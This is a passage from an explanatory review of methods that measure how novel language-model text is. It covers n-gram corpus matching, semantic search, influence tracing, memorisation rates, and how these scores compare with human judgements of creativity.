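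A famous poem would score zero because copies of it are all over the web, so Lu and colleagues removed from the corpus any document that shared at least 90% of the poem's words in the same order. For documents that shared between 30% and 90%, they asked a language model whether the document quoted the poem. They also removed documents that named its author or title. These removals are hard to avoid, but they can only raise a score, and the researchers made them only for human writing.

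### DJ Search

Checking each run of five or more words separately would take 21 look-ups for the bakery line and about 123,000 for a 500-word story. Lu and colleagues wrote an algorithm called DJ Search that needs far fewer. It keeps two pointers, one at the first word of the current run and one at the last. On the bakery line it works like this:

1. The search begins with words 1 to 5. The corpus has them, so the right pointer moves on one word. The corpus has words 1 to 6 too, so it moves on again.
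2. The corpus does not have words 1 to 7. It can't have any longer run that starts at word 1 either, so the left pointer moves to word 2.
3. Words 2 to 7 and words 3 to 7 are also missing. Moving only the left pointer would now leave a run of four words, so both pointers move, to words 4 to 8.
4. Words 4 to 8, 5 to 9 and 6 to 10 are all missing, and the text has ended.

That makes eight look-ups. The algorithm never has to check shorter runs inside one it has found, because a corpus that contains words 1 to 6 also contains words 2 to 6.

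Each look-up moves at least one pointer forward by a word, and neither pointer moves backwards. Neither can move more times than the text has words, so the number of look-ups is at most twice the number of words. The maximum is 20 look-ups for the bakery line and 1,000 for the story.

DJ Search can also match near-paraphrases. It first looks for an exact match with infini-gram. If there is none, it compares the run of words with passages from the documents that BM25 ranks as the best matches for the text. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. This search can easily miss a paraphrase in a document with very different vocabulary.

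The software compares two runs of words using a measure called Word Mover's Distance. It first discards common words such as "the" and "on". For each remaining word in one run, it finds the most similar word in the other, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1. Then it does the same in the other direction and keeps the larger distance, so that a short phrase doesn't match a long one just because the long one contains its words. The software can compute the similarity of every pair of words in the vocabulary once and reuse it, whereas embedding whole phrases would need a new computation for every run.

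Two runs match if the distance between them is below a cutoff. Lu and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.95, but this is presumably a similarity, since almost unrelated phrases would match at a distance that large.

Word Mover's Distance ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" count as the same phrase. It can also cause DJ Search's two-pointer method to miss matches. Because the distance is an average, a seven-word run can miss the cutoff while a nine-word run starting at the same word meets it, but DJ Search moves to the next starting word as soon as the seven-word run fails.

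### Showing the matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lets a reader see where a phrase came from, which a score doesn't. It highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens, and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

For each token in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run that starts there and occurs in the corpus. It does this by looking up the whole remainder of the answer with one search in the suffix array. The remainder usually isn't there, but one of the two passages on either side of where it would be sorted shares the longest possible opening with it. The tool then keeps only the spans whose words are jointly rarest, about 23 of them for a 450-token answer, because a long run of very common words gives little indication of its source.

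Finally, OLMoTrace merges overlapping spans before displaying them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which uses a modified version of the method, notes that a merged span may not appear anywhere in the corpus. For example, if one document contains "time is a river" and another contains "a river that flows", a reader could see "time is a river that flows" highlighted as a single match.

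Exact matching also works poorly when someone changes a few words of a copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables and functions. Each new name split a long match into short pieces that many other programs shared, so the true source no longer came first in the results. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable or function, and badly on excerpts of more than 15.

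### Comparing meanings across a whole corpus

A paraphrase is the equivalent of renaming in prose. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, therefore define an output as novel if the training corpus contains nothing close to it in meaning. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Split the corpus into chunks of up to 512 tokens and store an embedding of each. For the training corpora of the small SmolLM models, the chunks and the index take up about 20 terabytes.
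2. Compute an embedding of the output and retrieve the 100 chunks with the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. Cut the output and the retrieved chunks into pieces of a chosen length, between 50 and 500 tokens, and re-rank them with ColBERTv2. This model computes an embedding for each token in its context. It matches every token of the output with the most similar token in a candidate and adds up the similarities. Divide the total by the number of tokens, so that long pieces don't score higher just for being long, and keep the best match.
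4. Do the same for human writing that is not in the corpus, and divide the output's score by the human average. The result for the whole output is the median ratio over its pieces.

If the output's best match scores 0.6 per token and the human average is 0.75, the ratio is 0.8. A ratio under 1 means the output is more novel than the human baseline.

The search has two stages because ColBERTv2 is too slow to run on billions of tokens for every output. Single embeddings of 512 tokens are fast to compare, but they are much cruder than ColBERTv2. Davydov and colleagues checked whether 100 chunks were enough and found that the chunk ColBERTv2 scored highest usually came from the first 20 and hardly ever from the last ten.

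In one example, Davydov and colleagues asked two versions of the same SmolLM2 model what happens if you swallow gum. The base model answered that it is not harmful, and its answer was several times closer to the training corpus than the reference answer was. The post-trained version warned that gum can block the digestive system, and its answer was about half as close to the corpus as the reference answer. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the second is further from the corpus at least partly because it makes a different claim.

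The ratio also depends on which human text is in the denominator. If the human writers chose obscure subjects, their best matches will be poor, which lowers the human average and makes the model look less novel than it would against human text on common subjects. Davydov and colleagues try to compare texts on similar subjects, using reference answers as the baseline for mathematics and factual questions, and Reddit posts and scientific papers for open-ended writing.

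### Matching and causation

All these methods measure resemblance, and a passage can resemble an output without having influenced it. Causal attribution is the attempt to find the training examples that changed what the model produced. Liu and colleagues warn users of OLMoTrace not to treat the documents it displays as causes of the answer.

A training passage can match a model's output exactly and have almost no influence on it. The phrase "time is a river" must occur on a great many web pages, and if a developer deleted any one of them before training, the model would almost certainly still produce the phrase. A passage can also have a large influence on the output without resembling it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studied simple factual completions, such as the country in which Carleton College is located,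 and found that many of the influential passages did not state the fact. Some strengthened the model's general expectations about that type of fact, or about common names. A model could get Carleton College right partly because so many of the colleges in its training data are American.

The direct way to test for causation is to retrain the model without a given passage and see whether the output becomes less probable. Chang and colleagues used a corpus of 365 million passages, so testing every passage would take 365 million training runs, and developers can barely afford one run of a large model.

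Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients. The gradient of a passage is a list with one number per parameter, and it shows how the model's loss on that passage would change if each parameter changed slightly. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model finds a text improbable. If a passage and an output have similar gradients, then training on the passage should also make the output more probable. A common version of the estimate is

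change in the output's loss ≈ −g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(passage)

where g is the gradient and H records how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change.

Each gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters contains 8 billion numbers, so the gradients for 365 million passages would contain about three billion billion. H is larger still, with a row and a column for every parameter, so researchers can only approximate it. Chang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which still leaves about 24 trillion to store. Their method, TrackStar, covered all of a 160-billion-token corpus. The corpus behind OLMoTrace is about 29 times as large, and Liu and colleagues call gradient methods intractable at that scale.

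Searching a larger corpus is also harder. Chang and colleagues tested how well an earlier gradient method finds sentences that state a given fact. They used mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and near 0 if it comes far down the list. The method scored 0.401 when it searched among 300 wrong sentences for each fact, and 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

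They then compared TrackStar with BM25, which matches words and doesn't use the model. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that affect the model. To measure the effect, they gave the finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much more probable the right answer became. This test is much weaker than retraining the model without the passage, because it measures only the effect of one extra training step. Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the model overlapped more in larger models, so part of the mismatch may be specific to small models.

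Some researchers reduce the computation that causal methods need by first selecting the passages that most resemble the output and computing gradients only for those. Davydov and colleagues point out that this assumes influential passages lie close to the output, which nobody can guarantee. They rely on the same assumption when they take the lack of a close passage as evidence that the model composed the output and did not reuse existing text. But the results from TrackStar suggest that a model can depend on passages that look nothing like what it writes, so an output with no close match may still depend heavily on particular documents.

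## How much of what language models write already exists?

Language models rarely reproduce more than ten words in a row from existing text, but they often use short stock phrases. People do both too, so most corpus studies compare how much models reuse with how much people do. The result depends on the length of the phrase, how the software samples the model's output, and which human writers the researchers chose. Several of the studies date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that are now obsolete, so their numbers are out of date, but researchers still use their methods.

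### Familiar pairs of words in new sentences (2023)

McCoy and colleagues tested four small models. Three were trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, and the fourth was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In text from the Wikipedia models, 2% to 3% of two-word phrases were missing from the training corpus, compared with 6% in the human continuations of the same articles. For three-word phrases, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for people. Nearly all phrases longer than six words were new, and the models had slightly more new ones than people did.

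Sentence structure showed much the same pattern. The researchers compared the grammatical trees of sentences, ignoring the words, and found that 67% of GPT-2's sentences had a tree that no training sentence had, compared with 65% of people's. But 3% of GPT-2's pairs of grammatically linked words, such as "dog" as the subject of "barked", were new, compared with 5% of people's. These models were mostly putting familiar pairs of words into new sentences.

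GPT-2 also coined words, including "IKEA-ness". About 96% of its new words were well formed, but 7% clearly didn't suit their context, compared with 0.1% of the new words in human text. For example, it used "no-knockout" to describe a version of something in which you could be knocked out.

The models sometimes copied long passages. Several of GPT-2's outputs, each over 1,000 words long, appeared whole in its training corpus. McCoy and colleagues suspect that repetition in the training data causes this, because the copied runs of 100 words occurred there more than ten times each on average, while a random run of that length usually occurs once. For instance, the Wikipedia corpus has 159 formulaic articles about a rowing competition, and all three models trained on it reproduced the same 100 words from such an article.

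Without the limit to the 40 most probable tokens, the models were more novel than people at every phrase length.

### Larger models and cautious sampling (2024)

Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Pythia models and the Pile and got nearly the opposite result. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, wrote a higher share of new two-token phrases than people did (8% against 5%) but a lower share of new ten-token phrases (93% against 98%).

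Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain why their results differ from those of McCoy and colleagues, but there are also two simpler explanations. Merrill and colleagues let the models sample any token, and under that setting McCoy and colleagues had also found the models more novel in short phrases. For long phrases, the human baseline probably matters more. A quarter of the documents in the Pile's test set shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. Against that contaminated baseline, Pythia looked more novel than people at every length. It looked less novel in long phrases only against newer human text. The human text that McCoy and colleagues used may also have overlapped with the training data.

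Larger Pythia models reused more existing text. The longest match ending at each position averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and 6.2 for the largest. Human writing averaged 4.7, so the three smallest models scored as more original than people.

Sampling settings mattered more than model size. Lowering the largest model's temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised its average from 6.2 to 14.2 and cut the share of its ten-token phrases that were new from 93% to 71%. A comparison with people therefore means little unless it states the sampling settings, and chatbots usually use settings that keep randomness fairly low.

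Much of the copied text was boilerplate. One 64-token run was a real copy but hardly took anyone's ideas, because it came from a software licence notice that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

### Models against professional writers (2024)

Lu and colleagues compared models with accomplished writers, using extracts from books, popular modern poems and famous speeches. They gave five models, including ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat, the opening sentence of a human work and had them continue it. The human texts had a higher Creativity Index on average than the models' texts, by 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%.

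The models differed little from one another. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no reliable difference to its score either.

The matches in model text were also spread across fewer documents. For each text, the researchers looked for the 50 web documents that together covered the most words. Those 50 left 32.8% of the words in model text uncovered, compared with 56.6% in human text. Covering half of a text took an average of 13.4 documents for model text and 41.2 for human text. It is therefore easier to find a few existing pages that resemble a model's story than ones that resemble a novelist's, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the model drew on them.

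The human advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Removing documents that quote or name an author could only raise the human scores, and it would matter most for famous speeches, which many websites quote and discuss. Speeches were also where the gap was largest. The size of the gap also depends on which writers are chosen. The index for *The Hunger Games* was 35.4% higher than the index for *Twilight*, a wider gap than the one between the poets and the models.

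### Resemblance over whole passages

Phrase counts suggest that almost every phrase longer than about ten words is new. Davydov and colleagues searched by meaning instead and found resemblance over much longer stretches. With no prompt, or only an instruction to write something, the SmolLM models produced text closer to their pretraining corpus than human writing was. The difference shrank as passages grew longer but remained at 500 tokens.

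Part of this is probably due to subject matter, since a model with no prompt tends to write about whatever is common in its corpus, and any text on a common subject would have close neighbours there. When the models instead continued the first 1,000 tokens of a human document, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human author's, and SmolLM2's was only slightly less novel.

The results also varied by domain. On school mathematics problems, the models' correct answers were about as close to the corpus as the reference answers, which is unsurprising because there is often only one way to solve such problems. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, most of the models' correct answers were further from the corpus than the reference answers. In a rewriting task, the models' text was mostly about as novel as human text, and the post-trained SmolLM2 models' text was more novel.

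Davydov and colleagues also found that the SmolLM2 models with 360 million parameters produced more novel text than those with 1.7 billion. They interpret this as a sign that larger models memorise more, which agrees with the results for Pythia. But a weak model's text can also differ greatly from its corpus because it is badly written.

The researchers tried to rule this out by scoring only correct answers to mathematics and factual questions. This filter helps, but it changes which questions they compare, since the small base model solved 40 of the mathematics problems and the larger one solved 394. The filter is also lenient, as it accepted the doubtful warning about swallowed gum.

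*Death of the Novel(ty)* found that rarer expressions in text by OLMo and OLMo 2 were less likely to make sense in context. Human text showed no such relation. A distance score that rises when a model gets smaller may therefore reflect errors as well as independence from the corpus.

Other studies found no consistent effect of model size. Novelty showed no clear trend across GPT-2's four sizes or the sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat that Lu and colleagues tested. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The share of phrases missing from the training data differed by only about 3% between the two on story endings and practical problems, but the larger model's share was about 20% higher on lines of poetry.

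### Does post-training raise or lower novelty?

Three studies measured the same models before and after post-training. One found that novelty fell and two found that it rose.

| | Lu and colleagues | Padmakumar and colleagues | Davydov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo | OLMo 7B | SmolLM and SmolLM2 |
| Task | Several paragraphs of a novel | Story endings, single lines of poetry, practical problems | Mathematics, factual questions, rewriting, free writing |
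| Reference corpus | RedPajama, a web crawl | The model's own pretraining and post-training data | The model's own pretraining data only |
| Unit | Words inside matching runs of 5 to 12 words | Phrases of 4, 5 or 6 tokens | Meaning of pieces of 50 to 500 tokens |
| Effect of post-training | Index fell 30.1%, or 8.9% with paraphrases counted | Share of unseen 5-grams rose on all three tasks | SmolLM2 became more novel in all three benchmark domains |

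Padmakumar and colleagues found that the share of unseen 5-grams rose from 0.374 to 0.422 for story endings, from 0.413 to 0.705 for lines of poetry, and from 0.520 to 0.559 for the practical problems. Davydov and colleagues report curves rather than a single figure, and the swallowed-gum answers are one example of the rise.

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Lu and colleagues because of the reference corpus, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason. For the corpus to reverse the result, post-trained OLMo would have to favour phrases that are common in RedPajama but missing from its own training data, which is also largely web text and is larger than RedPajama. Padmakumar and colleagues also searched the post-training data, which could only lower the post-trained model's novelty score, yet the score still rose.

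The choice of models doesn't explain much either, because both studies tested OLMo. But the 30.1% is an average over three model families, so the fall for OLMo could be smaller. Padmakumar and colleagues compared only one pair of models.

The unit of comparison could in principle reverse the result. For example, one 100-word text might contain ten separate five-word matches, and another a single twelve-word match. Measured in 5-grams, the first text is 90% new and the second 92%. But the first has the higher Creativity Index, 7.5 against 7.0, because the index penalises long matches heavily. If post-training replaced many short stock phrases with a few long ones, 5-gram novelty would rise while the index fell.

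However, if this explanation were correct, the share of new 6-grams would fall, as it does from 100% to 93% in the example. Padmakumar and colleagues found that 6-gram novelty rose on every task, from 0.619 to 0.680 for stories, from 0.569 to 0.866 for poetry and from 0.747 to 0.781 for practical problems.

The tasks are a more likely explanation for the rise. Most of it came from poetry, where the model had to write one line that followed an instruction about its content and literary devices. Following an unusual instruction requires combining words that rarely occur together. The base model often failed to do this, even with five examples in its prompt, and an LLM judge gave its lines an average quality of 0.394, against 0.617 after post-training. A request for several paragraphs of a novel leaves the model far more room to use stock phrases. The rise was only 0.048 for story endings, the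 closest of the three tasks to novel writing.

Post-trained models give less varied answers, which may also have an effect like lowering the temperature. A lower temperature made Pythia reuse much more text, so the reduced variety could explain the fall that Lu and colleagues found. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has scored the same outputs by both methods.

The unit of comparison is a much better explanation for the difference between Lu and colleagues' findings and those of Davydov and colleagues. The index fell by 30.1% when only exact wording counted as a match, but by 8.9% when paraphrases also counted, so most of the change was in exact wording. A search by meaning over at least 50 tokens would detect a change in what the answer says, such as added advice or a warning, but would barely register a few stock phrases.

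Davydov and colleagues also left the post-training data out of their reference corpus, so anything the model picked up at that stage looks new. They checked pretraining text thoroughly, but their result can't distinguish newly composed text from text reused from post-training data. RedPajama probably lacks most post-training data as well, in which case the fall that Lu and colleagues measured is, if anything, smaller than the true one.

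*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) asked models for lists of ten words and scored how far apart in meaning the words were. Across five pairs of models, post-training raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words a model used over 40 lists from 296 to 97. GPT-5.4, one of the highest scorers, put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. So even if post-training moves single outputs further from the training corpus, it can still make a model's outputs more alike.

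### Newer open models (2026)

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* gives recent figures for three base models whose full training data is public. The largest is OLMo 3 32B, whose pretraining corpus has about 6 trillion tokens. The other two are Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, and DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text. The study counted outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (roughly 35 words) matching the training corpus word for word. It sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and stopped each output at 256 tokens.

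| What the model received | Outputs with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence close to the subjects of its training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |

The 41.4% for OLMo 3 reflects mostly copied code, which makes it less alarming. With no prompt, the model wrote something resembling code 82% of the time, and 72 of the 100 matched outputs that the researchers inspected were coding exercises or other code. The everyday sentences are a much better guide to ordinary writing, and the rate for those was under 1%. But people rarely ask for only one answer, and when the researchers drew ten outputs for each everyday sentence, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long copied run.

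Repetition in the corpus explains some of the copying but not all of it. In 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, Comma copied a run that occurs only once in the corpus, compared with 5.1% of outputs when it was given the opening of a training document. This matters for authors because a passage that occurs once is more likely to be one person's work than a licence or a template.

The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether these models copy more than people do. It also tested only base models and therefore doesn't settle the conflict over post-training for newer models. Its researchers warn that post-training could change the rate of copying in either direction.

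### Closed models

Nobody outside the companies can run these checks on models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, because their training data is secret.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave ordinary requests to eleven chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They then searched for the answers in 10 terabytes of public web text, which they used as a stand-in for training data. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the text was in strings of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. Explanatory writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters.

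For people doing comparable tasks, the median overlap was zero. But the human average for film reviews was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised, so averages can make human writing look less original than it usually is.

Chance accounts for some of the overlap, since 50 characters is only about nine words. To test for memorisation, Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about events before and after their training cutoffs. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests the models had memorised some of the wording. All these figures are lower bounds, because the web collection stopped in March 2022 and contained no private data.

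The gap between the available corpora and the models has grown since then. Tutone and colleagues computed the Creativity Index of stories by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro against RedPajama, a corpus from 2023.

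## Do people find the least attributable text creative?

A phrase that appears nowhere in a reference corpus may be a fresh image or a mistake, and counting phrases doesn't distinguish the two. Researchers have begun comparing the scores with people's judgements of the same texts. They have found a modest link when professional writers judge single phrases, and almost none when ordinary readers judge whole stories.

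### What professional writers marked

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, 26 professional writers closely read 100 short passages of fiction, with three writers reading each passage. Half came from stories in *The New Yorker* and were about 400 words each. The open models OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 32B wrote the other half from one-sentence summaries of the human passages and an instruction to imitate the author's style.

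Software split the passages into short expressions at the punctuation marks and highlighted the ones with enough unseen n-grams, about half of them. The writers judged each highlighted expression for sense, fit and novelty, and it counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. The instructions defined novel as "unusual, surprising, or original given the context of the text", and writers who called an expression novel had to say why. They could also mark creative expressions that the software had skipped, and they marked 226. The main study collected 7,542 ratings, and a small follow-up with passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 brought the total to 8,618.

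An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty, measured by perplexity, multiplied the odds of a "creative" verdict by about 1.95. Because creative verdicts are rare, the probability nearly doubles too. In the fitted model, for human text judged by a writer of average generosity, it rises from about 3.6% at average novelty to 6.8% at one standard deviation above average.

About 24% of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, and some used ordinary words. One writer picked "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen" because it interrupted an innocuous account of a date. But some very rare expressions didn't work. A writer objected to OLMo 2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust" as a mixed metaphor, and Claude 4.1's "tape suspended between her fingers like a frozen gesture" was also judged not to fit.

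A few of the phrases scored as familiar look very unusual, such as "the days of the week whisk by like panties". The formula probably explains this. If an odd sentence appears once in the corpus, then after its first few words the only recorded continuation is the rest of that sentence, so each further word gets a probability of 1 and the perplexity is very low. A low score for a long, strange phrase therefore suggests that the corpus contained the story itself or a quotation from it. The researchers looked for copies and removed two passages that a faulty search had let through. If they missed others, the true share of creative expressions with familiar wording is lower than 24%.

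### Reading the 91% figure

The writers judged about 91% of the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty not to be creative. This figure is little evidence against n-gram novelty as a measure of creativity without the rate for expressions in general.

That rate works out to a little under 5% from the study's other numbers. The writers called about 7% of the highlighted expressions novel, and removing those that failed on sense or fit leaves roughly 500 creative ratings. The writers also marked 226 expressions unprompted, which brings the total to about 730 of the 15,725 ratings in the analysis. In the most novel quarter, 9% of 3,928 ratings were creative.

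According to the paper, none of the writers judged the 91% to be creative, but that figure fits the data only if each rating is counted separately. Each expression had about three ratings, and 21% of the 1,384 different expressions in the top quarter were judged creative by at least one writer. In the whole set of about 5,500 expressions, 605 were judged creative by at least one writer.

| | Most novel quarter | All expressions |
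|---|---|---|
| Share of single ratings that were "creative" | 9% | about 5% |
| Share of expressions that at least one writer called creative | 21% | about 11% |

On either count, picking the most novel quarter roughly doubles the rate of creative expressions. But the share of ratings that were not creative falls only from 95% to 91%, because creative expressions are so rare that any moderately useful filter would still let through mostly uncreative ones. The filter also misses about half of the creative expressions.

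Low novelty is more informative. The least novel quarter of expressions contains 7% of the creative ones, compared with the 25% expected if novelty and creativity were unrelated. Writers were about seven times as likely to judge an expression creative if it was in the most novel quarter as if it was in the least novel quarter.

Part of this link may come from the study's design. The writers had to judge every expression the software highlighted, while any other expression counted as not novel unless a writer marked it unprompted. People probably call a phrase novel more readily when asked about it. Because the software chose which expressions to highlight by their unseen n-grams, the procedure could make novel wording look somewhat more creative than it is.

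The writers also disagreed a great deal about which phrases were novel. The researchers report agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, using a statistic they chose because the usual ones are unreliable when one answer is rare. But this statistic assumes that a writer marking at random would tick "novel" half the time. If three writers each ticked 7% of the expressions at random, the score would be about 0.74. The 427 highlighted expressions that anyone called novel received roughly 530 such ratings in total, so at least two-thirds of them must have been called novel by only one of the three writers. No automatic score could predict these judgments very well, because one writer's judgments were a poor guide to another's.

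### Rare wording that fits less well

Unlike people's, the OLMo models' rarer phrases tended to fit their context less well. For each standard deviation of added novelty, the odds that a phrase fitted fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for the newer OLMo 2, so the effect looked larger in the newer model. Only OLMo 2 differed clearly from human writers, as the difference between the first OLMo and people could be due to chance.

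The effect is real but small in absolute terms. The estimated chance that a writer of average strictness would judge an OLMo 2 phrase not to fit was about 1.3% at average novelty and 3.2% at two standard deviations above it. At average novelty, OLMo 2's phrases were judged to fit more often than those in *The New Yorker*.

The difference may come from how people and models arrive at a rare phrase. A novelist who writes one has usually considered it and kept it. The researchers sampled the OLMo models at a temperature of 1, so a rare phrase may just result from drawing an unlikely token and continuing from it. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed the same tendency, but the follow-up used only five passages from each, too few to establish it.

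### Film plots, odd solutions and research papers

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether automatic scores could tell apart texts already sorted into creative and uncreative groups. (The first author, Li-Chun Lu, is not the Lu who led the Creativity Index work.) They used film plots by people and by language models, unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems, and the introductions of papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected. An unconventional solution uses an object for a purpose its makers never intended.

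In the table, the group labelled creative comes first in each pair. The Creativity Index here is an average over phrase lengths of 5 to 7 words, so its maximum is 1.

| | Plots: human / model | Solutions: unconventional / conventional | Papers: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.0 / 7.4 | 14.0 / 14.1 | 8.6 / 8.5 |
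| Texts containing a common sentence template | 77% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 55% / 63% |
| LLM judge's rating | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The index clearly separated the two groups of plots but not the other two pairs. However, the plot labels are the weakest test of creativity, because the researchers labelled every human plot creative and every model plot uncreative. To check these labels, they had eighteen annotators compare 100 random pairs of one human and one model plot. The annotators chose the human plot as the more creative in 88 pairs, so the labels are mostly right.

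A larger problem is that the index could have produced the same gap just by detecting stock phrases. Models reuse these more than professional writers do, whether or not a particular plot is good. To test whether the index tracks creativity, a researcher would have to compare better plots with worse ones from the same source, either people or models.

The research papers come closer to such a test because their labels don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote them, and the index scored accepted and rejected papers the same. The solutions are a less fair test because the researchers rewrote both kinds in a consistent style. This removed most of the differences in wording that the index measures, so a near tie was likely. The result still confirms that the index can't detect an unusual idea in ordinary words.

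Even the gap between human and model plots depends on the settings. With a sample of the OLMo training corpus as reference, human plots scored 0.22 higher than model plots when only five-word phrases counted, and 0.09 higher when the score was averaged over phrases of 5 to 11 words. In a smaller trial with 30 plots of each kind, the researchers also counted phrases with similar meanings as matches, and the two groups scored 0.93 and 0.92. But for novels, the team that devised the index had found that counting close paraphrases widened the human lead.

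### Perplexity and sentence templates

People sometimes use perplexity as a creativity score because creative writing is supposed to be surprising. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* used a language model's probabilities to compute the perplexity of each whole text, and found very small differences between the groups. For plots, the gap was 0.3, compared with a standard deviation of about 4 within each group, and the model plots were less predictable.

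In Tutone and colleagues' study of short stories, readers rated less predictable stories slightly lower. The correlation was −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration (richness of detail). This is unsurprising, since clumsy grammar and stray changes of subject raise a whole text's perplexity, as original images do. Perplexity worked better in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, which applied it to single phrases and counted a phrase as creative only if it also made sense and fitted its context.

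A sentence template is a sequence of word classes, such as article, noun, verb, article, adjective, noun, that recurs in a collection of texts. Prose that often reuses a few templates feels formulaic even when the words change. Almost all the model plots contained at least one common template, compared with about three-quarters of the human ones. The models repeatedly wrote that a character's life or journey "takes a turn when" the character meets somebody, while no phrase was similarly common in the human plots.

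Templates were a worse measure of creativity in other tests. Unconventional solutions contained them more often than conventional ones, presumably because instructions for doing something odd are still worded like instructions. In write-ups of the same films, a common template appeared in 70% of the Wikipedia versions, 85% of those from one summary site and 5% of those from another. A score that varies so much with house style can't be a good measure of how creative a plot is.

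Some of the variation is an artefact of the method. The software keeps only the 100 most common templates of each length, so the share of texts with a match jumped from 23% at seven words to 47% at eight, even though longer templates should be rarer.

The researchers also tried the Semantic Novelty Score, which is meant to measure ideas rather than wording. A language model picked out the five most distinct concepts in each text, and software averaged the distances between their embeddings. The score barely separated the plots, tied on the solutions and was slightly higher for the rejected papers. Because it compares a text's concepts only with one another and not with a reference set, it measures variety within a text rather than novelty.

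### What ordinary readers rated

Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories from a Reddit forum where people write to a prompt, and had five recent models write 100 more. A group of 115 people, including students, academics and people with no connection to universities, rated the stories without knowing who had written what. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including novelty, surprise, value and overall creativity.

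The correlation between a story's Creativity Index and its rated creativity was 0.07, and for the other ten qualities it was at most 0.11. With 200 stories, the margin of error on a correlation this small is about 0.14 either way, so the result is compatible with no relation or a weak one.

Readers also saw little difference between the two groups of stories. They gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the model stories 3.27, a gap that could easily be chance. The only clear differences were that readers rated the model stories higher for elaboration and slightly higher for authenticity, meaning a genuine personal voice.

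The ratings are noisy, because each story had only 2.21 of them on average, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. If two strangers' ratings of the same stories correlate at 0.2, then by a rough calculation an average of 2.21 ratings would correlate at only about 0.6 with the average from a very large panel. A true correlation of 0.12 would then show up as 0.07. Even the upper end of the margin of error, about 0.2, would rise only to roughly 0.35 after correcting for this noise. More readers might have turned the null result into a weak positive correlation, but not a strong one.

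Translation may matter more. About 91% of participants were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories, while the models translated their own. The index compares wording with a mostly English corpus, so anyone who read an Italian version was judging sentences the index had never scored. Machine translation may also have made the human stories less unusual.

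### Why the studies disagree

Readers differ in what they find creative. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared stories of about five sentences that 60 people and 60 models wrote around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The human stories scored higher on automatic measures of novelty, surprise and diversity. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the model stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones.

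Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience rated the stories, and their ratings broadly agreed with the automatic measures. Ninety-six lay readers rated a subset of the stories and found the model stories more creative. The lay readers' ratings followed features such as the number of words, while the trained raters paid more attention to complexity of meaning.

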